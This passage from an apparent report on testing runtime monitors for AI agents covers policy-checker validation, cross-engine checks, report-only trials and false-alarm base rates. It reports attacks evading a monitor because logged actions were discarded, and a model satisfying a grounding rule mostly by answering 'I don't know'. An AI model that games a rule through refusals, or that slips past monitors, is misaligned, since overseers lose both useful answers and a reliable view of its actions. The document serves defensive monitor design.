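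Testers can also alter the traces. Kekatos and colleagues moved approvals across a time limit, changed identifiers, reordered events, and added irrelevant or duplicate ones. MonPoly gave the expected verdict in all 780 of these tests and on 1,400 generated traces. Kekatos and colleagues point out that they wrote the traces for the same policies MonPoly was checking, so the perfect scores show only that the logical operators work as specified.

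A rule can also pass its tests while rarely applying to anything. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked models where particular functions were defined in public software. Their rule required every file and function named in an answer to appear in something the model had read. An answer of "I don't know" names nothing, so it satisfies the rule. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from what it had read, the share of answers satisfying the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the increase came from refusals, and only 3.4% of answers were both correct and supported. The tester should therefore count how often a rule's condition comes true, as well as how often the agent breaks the rule.

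### What a second engine can find

Running the same formula on a second monitor can reveal programming errors. The two monitors may differ in whether they include the last moment of a 24-hour window, or in how they order events with the same timestamp.

The four programs that agreed on 347 of the 483 STAC attacks were a checker that Kekatos and colleagues wrote themselves, the standard version of MonPoly, VeriMon, and DejaVu, which other researchers built using a different algorithm. Programs this different are unlikely to share a programming error, but all four received the same formula and log, so a mistake in either would affect them all.

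Kekatos and colleagues attribute the 136 unreported attacks to final actions, such as edits to spam rules, that fall outside their five risky kinds. The program that prepared the log discarded these actions, so running more engines on the log would not have caught the attacks. Testing the rule itself requires people to label some raw sessions without seeing the monitor's output, and then compare their labels with its verdicts.

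### A trial in report-only mode

Before blocking anything, the retailer can run the monitor on real sessions and only record its verdicts. AgentLTL has a setting for this, which logs a warning and lets the call proceed. Staff should review the reported sessions, and also a random sample of the other sessions to find violations the monitor missed. If 300 randomly chosen harmless sessions produce no false alarms, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%.

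A report-only trial cannot show how the agent will react to being blocked. AgentLTL's results show that this reaction can raise or lower the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points or more. Xiao and colleagues' replays of recorded attacks have the same limitation, because a recording is accurate only up to the first call the monitor would have blocked. The next step is therefore a live trial with blocking turned on and a test payment system that moves no real money.

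### Why most alarms can be false

The trial should also measure how common real violations are, because this determines how many alarms are worth acting on. Suppose a company uses a monitor about as accurate as the five general rules on AgentDojo, which caught 70% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 29% of harmless runs. Suppose also that 1 run in 100 is an attack. In 10,000 runs:

- 100 are attacks, and the monitor reports 70 of them.
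- 9,900 are harmless, and the monitor reports 2,871 of them.
- Of the 2,941 alarms, 70 are right, or 2.4%.

Reviewing the alarms would take about 147 hours at three minutes each. If the monitor blocked instead, it would interrupt 41 harmless runs for every attack it stopped. An alarm is some evidence of an attack, since only 0.4% of the runs without one are attacks, but it is far too weak to justify blocking.

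This problem doesn't show up in the benchmark because most of its runs are attacks. Among AgentDojo's successful attacks and harmless runs, 1,354 of the same monitor's 1,390 alarms were right, or 97%. Even with ContrAgent's much better rates on R-Judge, 87% detection and 3% false alarms, only about 23% of alarms would be right if 1 run in 100 were bad. At that share of bad runs, a monitor with 70% detection would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% for half of its alarms to be right.

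This arithmetic is most damaging when a company treats a broken rule as a sign of something else, such as an attack. The retailer's approval rule is different because an unapproved $180 refund is a violation whether or not anyone meant harm. But errors in the log can still cause false alarms. If 1 large refund in 1,000 lacks approval and the log loses 1 approval in 1,000, about half of the reported violations will be false. This is another reason to query the approval system before blocking a refund.
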